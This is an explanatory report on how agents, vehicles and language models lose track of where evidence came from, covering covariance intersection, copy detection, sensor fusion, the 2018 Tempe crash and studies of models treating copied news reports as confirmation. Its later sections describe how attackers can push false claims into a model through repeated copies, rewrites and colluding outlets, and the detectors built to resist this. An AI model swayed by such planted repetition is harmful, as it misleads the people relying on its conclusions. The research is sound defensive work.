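When Bara added this correlation to the formula, coverage rose to between 94.0% and 95.3% for every number of reports. This result is weaker evidence than the planned comparisons because he decided to test the correction only after the simpler formula had failed, but the value of $\gamma$ came from companies outside the evaluation. Anyone running several copies of a model therefore needs a record of the shared document and also needs to know how often the copies misread it in the same way.

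A common defence against repeated reports is to merge those that look alike. Bara built a system that does this by converting each report's explanation into a list of numbers representing its content, then grouping explanations with similar lists. In a test on 200 companies, he gave the system four reports that came from either one memo or four. Separately, he used software to replace the explanations with stock text, worded either alike or differently, while leaving the revenue estimates unchanged. Changing the wording changed the average number of groups by 1.425. Using four memos instead of one changed it by 0.040, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

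With the similarity threshold that Bara had tuned on other companies, the system wrongly merged 62% of pairs from different memos when their wording was alike, and wrongly separated 85% of pairs from the same memo when their wording differed. No threshold brought both error rates below 85%. Bara describes this as a deliberately artificial stress test. Ordinary copies often share wording, as near-identical wire-service articles do, and a similarity detector can catch those. But a language model can rewrite one document in many styles, and careful readers of two different documents can describe them in the same words.

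These results come from one small model and one kind of synthetic memo, and Bara makes no claim about other model families. He rejected one larger model because he couldn't set the randomness of its output, and so couldn't draw independent repeat samples. The figure of 0.719 may be quite different for a model that is better at arithmetic, but I don't think the collapse in coverage depends on the model being weak. A model that read the memo perfectly would report its exact total every time, so all 32 reports would be identical. The naive formula would then make the interval $\sqrt{32}$ times narrower while the memo's error stayed the same, and coverage would be about 27%.

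### Covariance intersection

If an agent doesn't know how far two estimates depend on each other, it can combine them with a method that is safe for any degree of dependence. Simply assuming a high correlation can make the agent overconfident. Suppose two estimates have variances of 1 and 4, and the agent assumes a correlation of 0.9 between their errors when the true correlation is zero. The standard formula for correlated estimates then gives the worse estimate a negative weight, to cancel the error that the two supposedly share. The agent claims a variance of 0.54, but the real variance is 3.78, nearly four times that of the better estimate alone. *On the Equivalence of the General Covariance Union (GCU) and Minimum Enclosing* (2010) points out that exact fusion is guaranteed not to understate the variance only if the agent knows the correlation exactly.

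Covariance intersection avoids the need to know the correlation. For two estimates $x_A$ and $x_B$ with variances $P_A$ and $P_B$, the agent chooses a weight $\omega$ between 0 and 1 and calculates

$$\frac{1}{P}=\frac{\omega}{P_A}+\frac{1-\omega}{P_B},\qquad x=P\left(\frac{\omega\,x_A}{P_A}+\frac{(1-\omega)\,x_B}{P_B}\right).$$

Ordinary fusion adds the precisions (inverse variances) of two estimates, whereas covariance intersection takes a weighted average of the precisions. Graf (2026), in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, gives a simple example in which two estimates each have a variance of 1. The fused variance should be 0.5 if the estimates are independent and 1 if they are copies. Covariance intersection gives 1 in both cases.

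The variance it states is never too small, and for a single quantity the proof is short. The combined error is largest when the two errors always point the same way. Writing $s_A$ and $s_B$ for the two standard deviations, the standard deviation of the combined error is then $P\left(\omega/s_A+(1-\omega)/s_B\right)$. The square of a weighted average is never more than the weighted average of the squares, so the variance is at most

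$$P^2\left(\frac{\omega}{s_A^2}+\frac{1-\omega}{s_B^2}\right)=P^2\cdot\frac{1}{P}=P.$$

The same guarantee holds for estimates of several quantities at once, with matrices in place of variances. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends the method for cases such as combining the outputs of separate tracking systems, where the correlations are often unknown.

The guarantee also makes loops harmless. Moskovich and Carmi (2014), in *Low-Dimensional Topology of Information Fusion*, set a basic requirement that combining a piece of information with itself should neither add nor lose anything, and covariance intersection meets it. In the river example, when A receives B's estimate with a variance of 2, the best choice of $\omega$ makes A adopt that estimate. A's variance is then correctly 2, and further messages don't change it.

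But this works only because B knew that A's first message was independent of its own reading, so it could fuse the two in the ordinary way. If B had also used covariance intersection, both agents would have kept a variance of 4 however many messages they exchanged, and each would have wasted a good second reading. For a single quantity, covariance intersection never improves on the better of the two estimates, because minimising the variance puts all the weight on that estimate.

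Covariance intersection does better when each estimate is more precise in a different direction. Funk and colleagues consider two estimates of a target's position on a map. The first has a variance of 3 from east to west and 1 from north to south, and the second has variances of 1 and 4. Covariance intersection with the best single weight gives variances of about 1.59 and 1.50, a lower total than that of either estimate alone. If the agent knows that errors in one direction are unrelated to errors in the other, it can use a separate weight for each direction, and both variances fall to 1. In a simulation of 16 agents tracking 20 targets, using separate weights reduced the average error by 33%.

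Even a partial record of where the errors came from can recover some of the lost precision. *Optimality of Split Covariance Intersection Fusion* (2023) studies how to combine estimates when part of each error is known to be independent. Suppose two estimates each have a variance of 4, of which 2 comes from independent sensor noise and 2 from errors that may be shared. If the agent averages the estimates, the sensor noise contributes a variance of 1 and the possibly shared errors contribute at most 2. The agent can therefore safely claim a variance of 3. It would have to claim 4 if it knew nothing about how the errors were related, and could claim 2 if it knew they were entirely independent.

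Covariance intersection also requires that neither estimate understate its own error, as *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) states. If A has already double-counted its reading and reports a variance of 1.33 when the true figure is 2.22, the method will give A's estimate more weight than B's, even though B's reported variance is accurate. A text message that says the bridge is closed is even harder to use, because it comes with no variance.

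Covariance intersection is consistent with Bara's theorem because it doesn't distinguish copies from independent reports. The version for general probability distributions raises each distribution to a power, with the powers adding up to one, and multiplies the results. If two reports each give a probability of closure of 0.700, the combination is also 0.700. This is correct for copies but 0.145 too low for independent reports, so an agent that uses the method risks underconfidence to avoid overconfidence. Ten independent reports would still leave it at 0.700, when the correct probability is 0.9998. An agent that sends ambulances might tolerate this for a while, but it could also end up waiting for a level of certainty that the method can't produce from such reports.

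### Inferring copying from shared errors

Copy detection aims to identify which sources depend on each other. It grew out of work on websites, where false stories can spread from one site to many. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) gives the examples of a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report of a second United Airlines bankruptcy. If enough sites carry the same false story, a majority vote will pick it.

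*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) presents a method based on the fact that a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. Two accurate, independent sources will often give the same correct answer but will seldom make the same mistake. A shared mistake therefore suggests copying, as it would to a teacher who found the same odd mistake in two exam papers.

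A simplified version of the calculation shows how strong this evidence can be. Suppose two websites list the years in which various bridges opened. Each is right 80% of the time and, when wrong, is equally likely to give any of ten incorrect years. If the sites are independent, the probability that both give the same wrong year for a bridge is 0.2² / 10 = 0.004. If one site instead copies half of its entries from the other and researches the rest itself, the probability rises to 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.004 = 0.102. The table gives all three possible outcomes.

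| Outcome for one bridge | Independent sites | One site copies half its entries | Change in the odds of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same correct year | 0.640 | 0.720 | × 1.125 |
| Same wrong year | 0.004 | 0.102 | × 25.5 |
| Different years | 0.356 | 0.178 | × 0.5 |

If the sites agree on the correct year for nine bridges and differ on a tenth, the odds of copying rise by a factor of only 1.4, but if two of the nine shared answers are wrong, the factor is about 740. In the second case, an agent that initially gave copying a 10% chance would raise that to about 99%. It could then count the second site as roughly half a vote, because half of that site's entries still appear to be its own research.

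To use this evidence, the agent has to know which answers are wrong, but it can't trust a vote on the right answers until it knows which sources copied from which. Dong and colleagues therefore use an algorithm that alternates between the two problems. It estimates which values are true, infers from those estimates which sources depend on each other, and then revises the estimates to account for that dependence. An extension also estimates how accurate each source is. As with estimating reliability without labelled truth, a poor initial estimate can lead to wrong results. If most sites carry the same false year, the algorithm may begin by accepting it, and the sites that copied it will then look accurate.

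Copy detection can infer copying from the sources' reports alone without contradicting Bara's theorem, because it uses a long history of reports, while the theorem allows the agent only a single pair. Two independent sources that are each right 70% of the time would agree on ten yes-or-no questions in a row only about once in 230 tries, so such a run is good evidence of a link even if nobody learns the answers. This assumes that the agent knows the sources' reliability, because two sources that are always right would also agree every time. Shared errors help to distinguish a link from high reliability.

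The agent must also have kept the source's name on every report. It doesn't need a record of lineage, but without the names, as in the fused river estimate, it can't compare the two sources' histories. The questions also need to allow enough different mistakes. A report on whether a bridge is open or closed can be wrong in only one way, so with the same 80% accuracy, a shared error multiplies the odds of copying by 3 instead of 25.5.

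Sources can also share errors without copying each other, as when two drivers rely on the same misprinted map. Mistaking this for copying does little harm if an agent only wants to weight the drivers' reports, because the reports do tend to be wrong together. The mistake matters more to an investigator, who might accuse one driver of repeating the other and never look at the map.

A history of independence can also mislead an agent. Three newspapers may send their own reporters to most events and rarely share an error, then all run the same agency story on the night of the flood. Going by their record, the agent would count their agreement about the bridge as three reports, when it is worth one. Nothing in that record shows that this night was different, so the agent is back in the position that Bara describes. A newly started language-model agent poses the same problem because it has no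 record of its own, and the software that manages such agents can start a new one for every question.

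## How do robots and vehicles lose track of which sensor said what?

A vehicle starts with better records of where its data came from than an agent that reads news articles, because each reading arrives with its sensor's identifier. The main sensors are usually cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light. The vehicle loses track of which sensor said what when its software combines the readings into one picture of the road. Engineers call this early, middle or late fusion, depending on how far the software processes each sensor's data before combining it.

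### Early, middle and late fusion

Early fusion combines raw or nearly raw measurements. For example, the software can give each lidar point the colour of the matching pixel in the camera image. Each point is then a row of numbers, with its position from the lidar and its colour from the camera, so the column still identifies the sensor. The first layer of the object-detection network mixes these columns into weighted sums. After that layer, nobody can assign a detection, such as a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, to one sensor.

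In middle fusion, each sensor has its own network that turns raw data into features, which are numbers describing things like edges and surfaces. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) explains that methods of this kind typically move the camera and lidar features onto a shared map of the road seen from above. If the software places the two sets of features side by side, each square of the map still has one list of numbers per sensor. The next layer mixes the lists, so the numbers are no longer separated by sensor, and every later detection uses the mixture. Radar features can be added to the map in the same way, and the same layer mixes them with the rest.

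Late fusion runs a complete detector on each sensor's data, then matches detections of the same object and merges their positions. Until the merge, each detection comes from a known sensor. The merged object loses this link to its sources if the software stores only its position and not the names of the contributing sensors.

Late fusion therefore makes it easiest to keep origins, but it can discard useful evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a pedestrian is standing at a spot, and the camera and the lidar each independently pick up a faint signal that is five times as likely if she is there as if she is not. Either signal alone raises the probability to 36%, and both together raise it to 74%. If each detector lists only objects that it considers more likely than not, neither lists the pedestrian, so the merging step receives neither signal. A network that combines the signals earlier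 could detect her.

### Several sensors in one hidden state

Some vehicles use a learned world model, a neural network that compresses sensor measurements into a hidden state and predicts how that state will change. *A Survey of World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes models that combine camera images, lidar scans, radar echoes and maps into a single representation. The planner reads this representation instead of the sensors.

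*Dreamer-SAC* (2026) shows a simple version of the process. One network encodes the image from a front camera. The system also encodes a list of 125 numbers, made up of 120 lidar distances and information about the car itself, such as its speed and steering angle. It then places the two codes end to end. At this point, an engineer can still tell the camera's part from the rest, although the lidar distances and the car's speed already share a code. The model then encodes the joined codes into its hidden state, where the camera's part is no longer separate. The hidden state also carries information forward from earlier moments, so the time of a reading becomes as hard to recover as its source.

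Other models mix sensor data from the start. *DriveUniTok* (Xu, Leng and colleagues, 2026) encodes camera images, lidar depth and the car's own movement in 584 short lists of 16 numbers each. 576 lists start from positions in the image and eight from the car's movement. Every layer of the encoder mixes information between the lists, adds camera features, mixes again, adds lidar features and mixes once more. Sensor identity is therefore gone after the first layer, and each list ends up with evidence from all three inputs. A later step compresses five successive frames into one.

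A decoder can turn the 584 lists back into an image, a depth map and a path, but these outputs can't be relied on to show what each sensor measured, because all three come from the same mixed lists. If glare in the camera image has distorted the hidden state, the decoded depth map may be wrong even though the lidar worked perfectly.

Mixing the inputs keeps the number of lists at 584 however many kinds of sensor feed into them, roughly half of what separate codes would need. Xu and colleagues also report that on NAVSIM, a driving benchmark, the mixed version predicts and plans better than separate codes and uses less computation. Keeping the origin of each item in the hidden state would undo some of these reductions.

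### Testing a reading before fusion

While readings are still labelled by sensor, a vehicle can check each sensor against the values it expects. Tracking systems often use a Kalman filter, which predicts the next value of a quantity, compares the prediction with the new reading and corrects its estimate using the precision weighting described earlier for river gauges. The difference between the reading and the prediction is called the innovation. The vehicle can test whether a sensor's innovation is larger than the filter's stated uncertainty can explain.

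Suppose a delivery robot predicts that it is 100 metres along a street, with a variance of 5, and its satellite receiver, which has an error variance of 4, puts it at 106 metres. The errors of prediction and receiver are independent, so the variance of their difference is 9. *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) gives the standard test statistic, which for a single number is

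$$d=\frac{(\text{reading}-\text{prediction})^2}{\text{prediction variance}+\text{sensor variance}}=\frac{6^2}{5+4}=\frac{36}{9}=4.$$

If the filter's variances are right and the errors are Gaussian, $d$ follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, the distribution of a squared standard Gaussian variable. A value above 3.84 then occurs only 5% of the time, so the 106-metre reading fails the test at the 95% level.

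Without the test, the filter would move its estimate 5/9 of the way to the reading, or 3.3 metres. *NDKF* (2025), which describes a filter for networks of sensors, says the filter can respond to a failed test by skipping the reading or by assuming a larger sensor error. If the filter multiplied the receiver's variance by four, the estimate would move only 1.4 metres. *NDKF* combines the results of different sensors by covariance intersection, but notes that this method doesn't reject faulty readings by itself.

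The test loses much of its power if the software fuses the readings first. Suppose the robot has two such receivers, one reading 106 metres and the other 100. Their average is 103 metres, with an error variance of 2, so $d$ is 9/7, or about 1.3, which easily passes the test.

Labels also help to distinguish faults from chance failures. A healthy sensor fails the 95% test once in 20 readings on average, so at ten readings a second it causes a false alarm about every two seconds. The method in *Progress-Based Fault Detection* therefore marks a sensor as suspect only after several failures in a row, and as faulty only after a longer run. If the innovations are independent, three consecutive failures happen by chance about once in 8,000 tries. But the software can count consecutive failures only if each reading is labeled with the sensor it came from.

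The innovation test assumes the prediction is sound. *Real-Time Sensor Anomaly Detection and Recovery in Connected Automated Vehicle Sensors* (2019) gives an example in which a half-second delay and an imperfect model shift the innovations away from zero, making the test unreliable. A sensor that drifts slowly may also pass every time, because each accepted reading moves the next prediction slightly towards the error.

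Discarding failed readings changes the statistics of those that remain, as *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) describes. For a well-tuned filter that reads one quantity, $d$ averages 1 over all readings but about 0.76 over those that pass the 95% test. An engineer who kept only the accepted readings might conclude that the filter's stated uncertainty was too high and reduce it, which would make the filter reject more good readings. To avoid this, the engineer has to keep the rejected readings too.

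### Outvoting faulty sensors

A system can also check its sensors against one another. Suppose $n$ sensors read the same quantity directly and without noise, but up to $q$ of them may report anything. The uncorrupted sensors are guaranteed to outvote the corrupted ones only if $n$ exceeds $2q$. With five river gauges, two of them corrupted, the other three will agree on the true height, say 310 cm, and outvote any false value. With four gauges, two of them corrupted, two may read 310 cm and two 340 cm. The readings would be the same whichever pair was corrupted, so no algorithm can choose the true height in both cases.

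*Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014) explains a limit in more general systems the same way: if half or more of the sensors are under attack, different states of the world can produce identical measurements. *Secure State Estimation with Byzantine Sensors* (2019) shows that if $q$ sensors may be corrupted, exact recovery without noise requires that the state can still be calculated after removing any $2q$ of the sensors, so having more than $2q$ sensors isn't always enough. If a car has one camera, one lidar and one radar, and any one of them may be corrupted, each must be able to determine the whole state alone. A camera that detects a pedestrian but can't measure her distance doesn't meet this condition.

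The vote requires stable identities because each physical sensor must have only one vote. If a faulty gauge reconnects under a new name while its old reading remains in the system, it counts twice. Stable identities also matter when an agent can't determine the state from readings taken at a single moment. For example, it needs position readings from at least two times to find an object's speed. For such problems, *Fast state estimation under sensor attacks* (2020) assumes that the set of attacked sensors stays the same over time.

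Suppose an agent reads five sensors, and the same two are always corrupted. The other three have entirely clean records, which the agent can look for. But if the software numbers the readings in order of arrival, so that "sensor 3" is a different device each time, all five numbered records may contain a false reading after three rounds, and the agent has no clean record to find. It could still take the median reading in each round if all five sensors measured the same quantity directly, but it wouldn't learn which two devices to repair.

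Faults with a common cause quickly reach the number of faults allowed. If low sun blinds three of a car's five cameras, then $q$ is 3 and the blinded cameras are the majority.

### Learned fusion with missing or corrupted sensors

Neural networks that fuse sensor data don't usually include an explicit vote between sensors. *MSC-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested how six detectors that find objects from camera and lidar data cope with faults. The researchers corrupted data from nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, in 16 ways, each at three levels of severity. The corruptions included fog, snow, lost camera images, missing lidar beams and misalignment between camera and lidar. The researchers then divided each detector's average score under corruption by its score on clean data.

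| Detector | Clean score | Share of clean score kept under corruption |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 71.4 | 54.9% |
| DeepInteraction | 69.1 | 59.0% |
| SparseFusion | 73.2 | 60.1% |
| TransFusion | 70.8 | 60.1% |
| Is-Fusion | 74.0 | 62.1% |
| CMT | 72.9 | 67.2% |

BEVFusion, which uses middle fusion on a shared overhead map, kept the smallest share. SparseFusion runs parallel detectors and merges later, but it did no better than TransFusion, so a later merge doesn't guarantee robustness. Nor does a high score on clean data, since Is-Fusion had the highest but was well behind CMT under corruption. Losing either camera views or part of the lidar's echoes had little effect, but losing both at once did serious damage. A detector can often fall back on its other sensor, so a test that breaks only one at a time may overstate its safety.

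*SARFusion* (2026) notes that CMT's developers sometimes hid one sensor's data from it during training. This probably helped, but CMT also used larger images and a different camera network from the other five, so the benchmark can't show how much of its lead came from this training method.

*MambaFusion* (2026) reports how such a detector performs when one type of sensor fails completely. The detector was trained with sensors dropped at random, using a dropout probability of 0.15. It kept 87.9% of its normal nuScenes score without cameras and 79.7% without lidar. For mean average precision, the figures were 85.2% and 67.3%. Losing lidar lowers the scores more because lidar measures the positions of objects precisely, while cameras can only infer them.

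A hidden state can also bridge short gaps in sensor data. *From Pixels to Cooperation* (2025) describes several agents that share a world model combining images and sound. When the researchers replaced one agent's sound input with zeros for half of the steps, the share of tasks completed fell only from 91.4% to 85.2%. The paper attributes this to the model's memory of where the target was likely to be. During a gap, however, the planner acts on a remembered position, and the hidden state doesn't label that position as remembered rather than newly measured.

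Other systems learn how much to rely on each sensor. *SARFusion* estimates how reliable the sensors are across the whole scene, adds evidence about each possible object, and chooses whether to process that object through a camera branch, a lidar branch or a combined one. If the software logged this choice, an engineer would have a partial record of which sensor a detection relied on. When lidar data were unavailable, a detector with learned weighting in *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025) used its camera to find objects that BEVFusion missed. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) instead corrects damaged camera or lidar features while the two are still separate, before they enter an existing detector.

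Training with dropped sensors prepares a network for a missing input but doesn't teach it to identify a false one. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a learned counterpart of the innovation test. The agent predicts its next hidden state with DreamerV3, a widely used world model, then measures how far the new observations would change that prediction, a quantity called surprise. If surprise is unusually high, the agent searches for the subset of sensors that produces the least surprise and encodes only their readings.

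The researchers tested the method in two simulators, adding noise such as glare, blocked views and delays without telling the agent which sensors they had affected. In Safety Gymnasium, the method was consistently the most robust of those they compared. In the driving simulator CARLA, it coped with random Gaussian noise about as well as an agent trained with that noise. But every experiment left at least one sensor unaffected. Preferring unsurprising sensors is also dangerous, because real events can be surprising too. If a child runs into the road and only one camera sees her, that camera may produce the most surprise, and the agent could switch it off.

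### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported that radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019).

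The system fused camera, lidar and radar data to classify each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the goal it assigned to that class, such as following the lane, and from the object's tracking history, which recorded where the sensors had already detected it. Each time the woman's classification changed, the system stopped using her earlier tracking history and treated her as a new object.

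| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, by radar | None |
| 5.2 | Other, by lidar | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, by lidar | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, by lidar | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other, by lidar | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, by lidar | Stationary |
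| 2.5 | Bicycle, by lidar | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other, by lidar | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, by lidar | In the car's lane |

The radar had estimated her speed at the first detection. When lidar detected an object 0.4 seconds later, the system could not determine the object's speed. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that this was the lidar's first detection of the object and that the system had no tracking history for it.

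At 2.5 seconds before impact, the system had only a tenth of a second of history for predicting her path, because it had just classified her as a bicycle for the first time. A person walking at a normal 1.4 metres per second covers 14 centimetres in that time, which reveals little about where she is going. At that speed, she would have covered more than four metres since the radar first detected her, mostly sideways across the road. Linking those positions would have given the system clear evidence that she was crossing.

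The car's log still shows whether radar or lidar supplied each classification, but the car lost the link between successive detections of one person. An agent can therefore label every reading with the correct sensor and still fail to use the readings together, because it has no record that they concern the same object.

The NTSB gave three reasons for the wrong path predictions: the loss of history, the system's failure to recognise the woman as a pedestrian, and its designers' failure to include crossing the road away from a crosswalk as a possible goal. The timeline suggests that keeping the history might not have been enough by itself. Between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before impact, the classification stayed at "bicycle" and a second of new history built up, yet the system still predicted that she would follow the left lane.

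The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, rather than any of this. It found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the force of the impact. Uber contributed through its poor assessment of safety risks, its weak supervision of operators and its failure to guard against their growing inattentive. The pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing also contributed.

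Other design decisions limited what the car could do once it detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact. The system suppressed braking for one second to guard against false alarms, and it would not brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking. In a Volvo simulation that assumed ideal sensors, this braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

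After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes. In Uber's simulation, a later version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted her path correctly and braked in time. But Uber had also made the software allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk and removed the one-second delay in braking, so the simulation can't show how much keeping the earlier positions contributed.

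## Do language models count copies as independent confirmation?

In Bara's experiment, a language model read the memos, but a formula combined its reports. Many agents have the language model do both, by putting every retrieved article and message into its input and asking for a conclusion. Some models accept a claim far more often after seeing three copies of a report than after seeing one. Others discount exact copies but give too much weight to related reports that are worded differently. The strongest models tested so far weigh dependent reports almost perfectly when the prompt states exactly how the reports depend on each other. Telling those models to count each source only once makes their answers worse.

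### Three reprints of an invented claim

*Copies Are Not Confirmations*, which measured copying between news outlets, also tested how four language models treat such copies by asking them to judge claims true or false. The most informative were 80 false claims about invented people, because the models could not check them against their training. Each claim came with either one report or several identical reports attributed to different invented outlets. The copies add no evidence, so a model that weighed them correctly would accept a claim equally often in both cases.

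| Share of lies accepted | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three different wordings | Three copies and a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| phi4 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

With three copies instead of one report, Llama 3.2 changed its answer from false to true on 52 of the 80 lies and never changed in the other direction. Phi4 changed from false to true on 55. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance of lies rose, but not by a statistically significant amount, and Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted almost all of them with one report. The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as lies, so their answers depended on the reports, and they had no other way to tell truth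 from falsehood. All four are older models, and Llama 3.2 and phi4 are also small, so the rates may not hold for current systems.

The researchers also let the models answer "unsure", because forcing a choice between true and false could exaggerate the effect. With that option, phi4 called 33% of the lies true after one report and 96% after three copies. Gemini 2.5 Pro called 11% true after one report and 59% after three copies.

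Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted fewer lies with ten copies than with three, and the researchers don't establish why. Prompt length does not explain phi4's drop, because the model accepted 93% of the lies when the prompt contained three copies and seven unrelated reports. Some of phi4's answers exceeded the length limit and counted as rejections, but excluding them only raises its acceptance rate with ten copies from 50% to 61%.

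### Wording, outlets and source labels

The models differed in what they took as confirmation. Llama 3.2 responded to the number of outlets, and accepted none of the lies when all three copies carried the same outlet's name. phi4 still accepted 62% of them, so repetition alone also influenced it. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to wording, and accepted all 80 lies when three outlets phrased the claim differently. None of these signs shows that anyone checked the claim independently, and someone spreading a lie can easily produce all of them.

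Labels also had uneven effects. When a note stated that the reports were reprints of one wire story, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the lies, but also none of the true claims about invented people. It had accepted about 64% of the lies when given a single report, and would have accepted about as many here if it had used the note to count the copies as one. The note therefore seems to have worked as a general warning. A false note that the copies were independent did not significantly raise acceptance in any model. Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash responded more to a plain table that listed the same wire-story number beside each outlet than to the reprint note. Neither the table nor the reprint note made a significant difference to phi4.

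Attributing the copies to Reuters, AP and BBC News didn't raise acceptance in any of the models either, and phi4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted identical text less often under those names. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that models prefer institutional sources, but in that study the sources contradicted each other, so the model had to choose between them. Even there the preference was fragile. According to *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2026), the study's main result was that repeating one source word for word swayed models as strongly as real agreement among several sources.

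The way software divides text into records also changes how much weight a model gives it. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, gave four small models 160 words from one document in favour of one side of a disputed question, either as one record or as four records of 40 words each. Splitting the text raised the relative likelihood of a prepared answer for that side by 10 to 33 percentage points, although the words and their order were the same. Merging passages from four separate sources into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points.

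In seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset, splitting the document had a larger effect than lengthening it from 40 words to 160. A further control varied only how many slots held text, keeping the number of slots and the prompt length fixed, and the effect was in the same direction throughout. Retrieval software that cuts long articles into passages may therefore unintentionally give a long article more weight than a short one, because the long article supplies more passages.

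Ross and colleagues gave models documents about fictional events and asked each model for a single fact. Adding copies or paraphrases of one document did not significantly increase correct answers, which seems at first to contradict the findings above. Adding documents from other genres, such as a blog post beside a news item, improved correctness by 17% to 47%.

But every document supported the same answer, so the model only had to find it, not assess whether it was true. The documents from other genres presumably helped by presenting the fact in a form the model could process more easily. Repetition can therefore lead a model to accept a claim it would otherwise treat as uncertain, without helping a model that has failed to interpret the claim.

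### Showing the model one report per chain

A developer whose model ignores notes about a common source can remove the copies before the model sees them. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* tested this in a simulated 30-day news stream. One model judged which claims to accept, and a smaller model trained on the accepted ones. Each lie appeared in one original report and ten copies. The judge saw either all the reports, up to a limit of ten, or only the earliest report from each group that a detector had linked as near-copies.

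With one report per chain, the share of copied lies accepted fell from 57% to 33% for phi4, from 56% to 35% for Llama 3.2, from 63% to 47% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 75% to 65% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which usually accepted a claim even after a single report. The share of true claims accepted fell less, by at most 4.2 percentage points on average.

How much this can achieve depends on the detector, which links about 92% of lightly edited copies to their original. If it misses each copy independently, the chance that it misses at least one of ten is $1-0.92^{10}\approx 0.57$. The judge then sees two apparently separate reports, and an attacker can raise that chance by sending more copies. Rewording defeats the detector, because it compares runs of five words. It linked none of the 200 articles that phi4 had rewritten.

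The researchers therefore added a second test, based on names and figures. A rewritten article tends to keep those in the original, while a reporter who covers the event separately usually adds new ones. The test treats a report as a copy if more than 60% of its names, numbers and quotations also appear in an earlier, similar report. It caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent articles. But it caught just 17% of ordinary newspaper articles that shared a source, because journalists who rework a wire story usually add details of their own.

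The researchers then ran both detectors on 15,084 real news articles into which they had inserted the claims.

| Lies spread by | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Rewrites | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| Rewrites with invented details | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Two colluding outlets | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

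The result for copies looks better than it should because the researchers found those chains with the same text detector. The result for rewrites doesn't have this problem. It was better than in the simulation partly because the detector's misses tended to fall in the same groups. At least one rewrite escaped detection in 15% of the 20 groups of ten, compared with the 46% expected if misses were independent.

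Removing copies lowered the share of true claims that phi4 accepted by 2.4 percentage points. The drop for Llama 3.2 was ten points, because repetition had also led it to accept true claims. Removing copies did not help against collusion, in which two outlets agree on a lie and each writes its own article, because neither article derives from the other. An agent might still detect collusion from a long history of shared errors, but not from one pair of articles.

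### Two papers from one clinical trial

Related reports often differ in content as well as wording. A clinical trial may lead to a main paper and later papers on subgroups, safety or long-term results. The later papers can add useful detail, but they don't independently confirm the main paper because they report on the same trial. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models distinguish such papers from reports of a separate trial.

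One case concerns erenumab, a drug that prevents migraine. The model starts with the main report of a trial called STRIVE. In the recognition task, it sees a later analysis of STRIVE beside the main report of a separate trial, ARISE, and has to pick the independent one. In the aggregation task, run as a new conversation, it sees only one of those two papers and has to assess the combined evidence, including whether the added paper provides independent corroboration.

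GPT-5.5 picked the independent trial in all 10 calls for each of three medical questions. But in the aggregation task, it marked the second paper from the same trial as independent corroboration in all 5 calls for each question. In all 45 control calls, which contained either an exact repeat or no new evidence, it correctly judged that nothing had been added.

In two later cases, the researchers labelled every paper with its trial and told the model to combine the evidence by trial. In both cases, GPT-5.5 went from making the mistake in 4 of 5 calls to never making it, and it still credited the independent trial every time. Ministral-3-8B went from five mistakes to none in one case and gave no usable answers about the same-trial paper in the other. The smaller Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B made the mistake in every call, with or without the labels.

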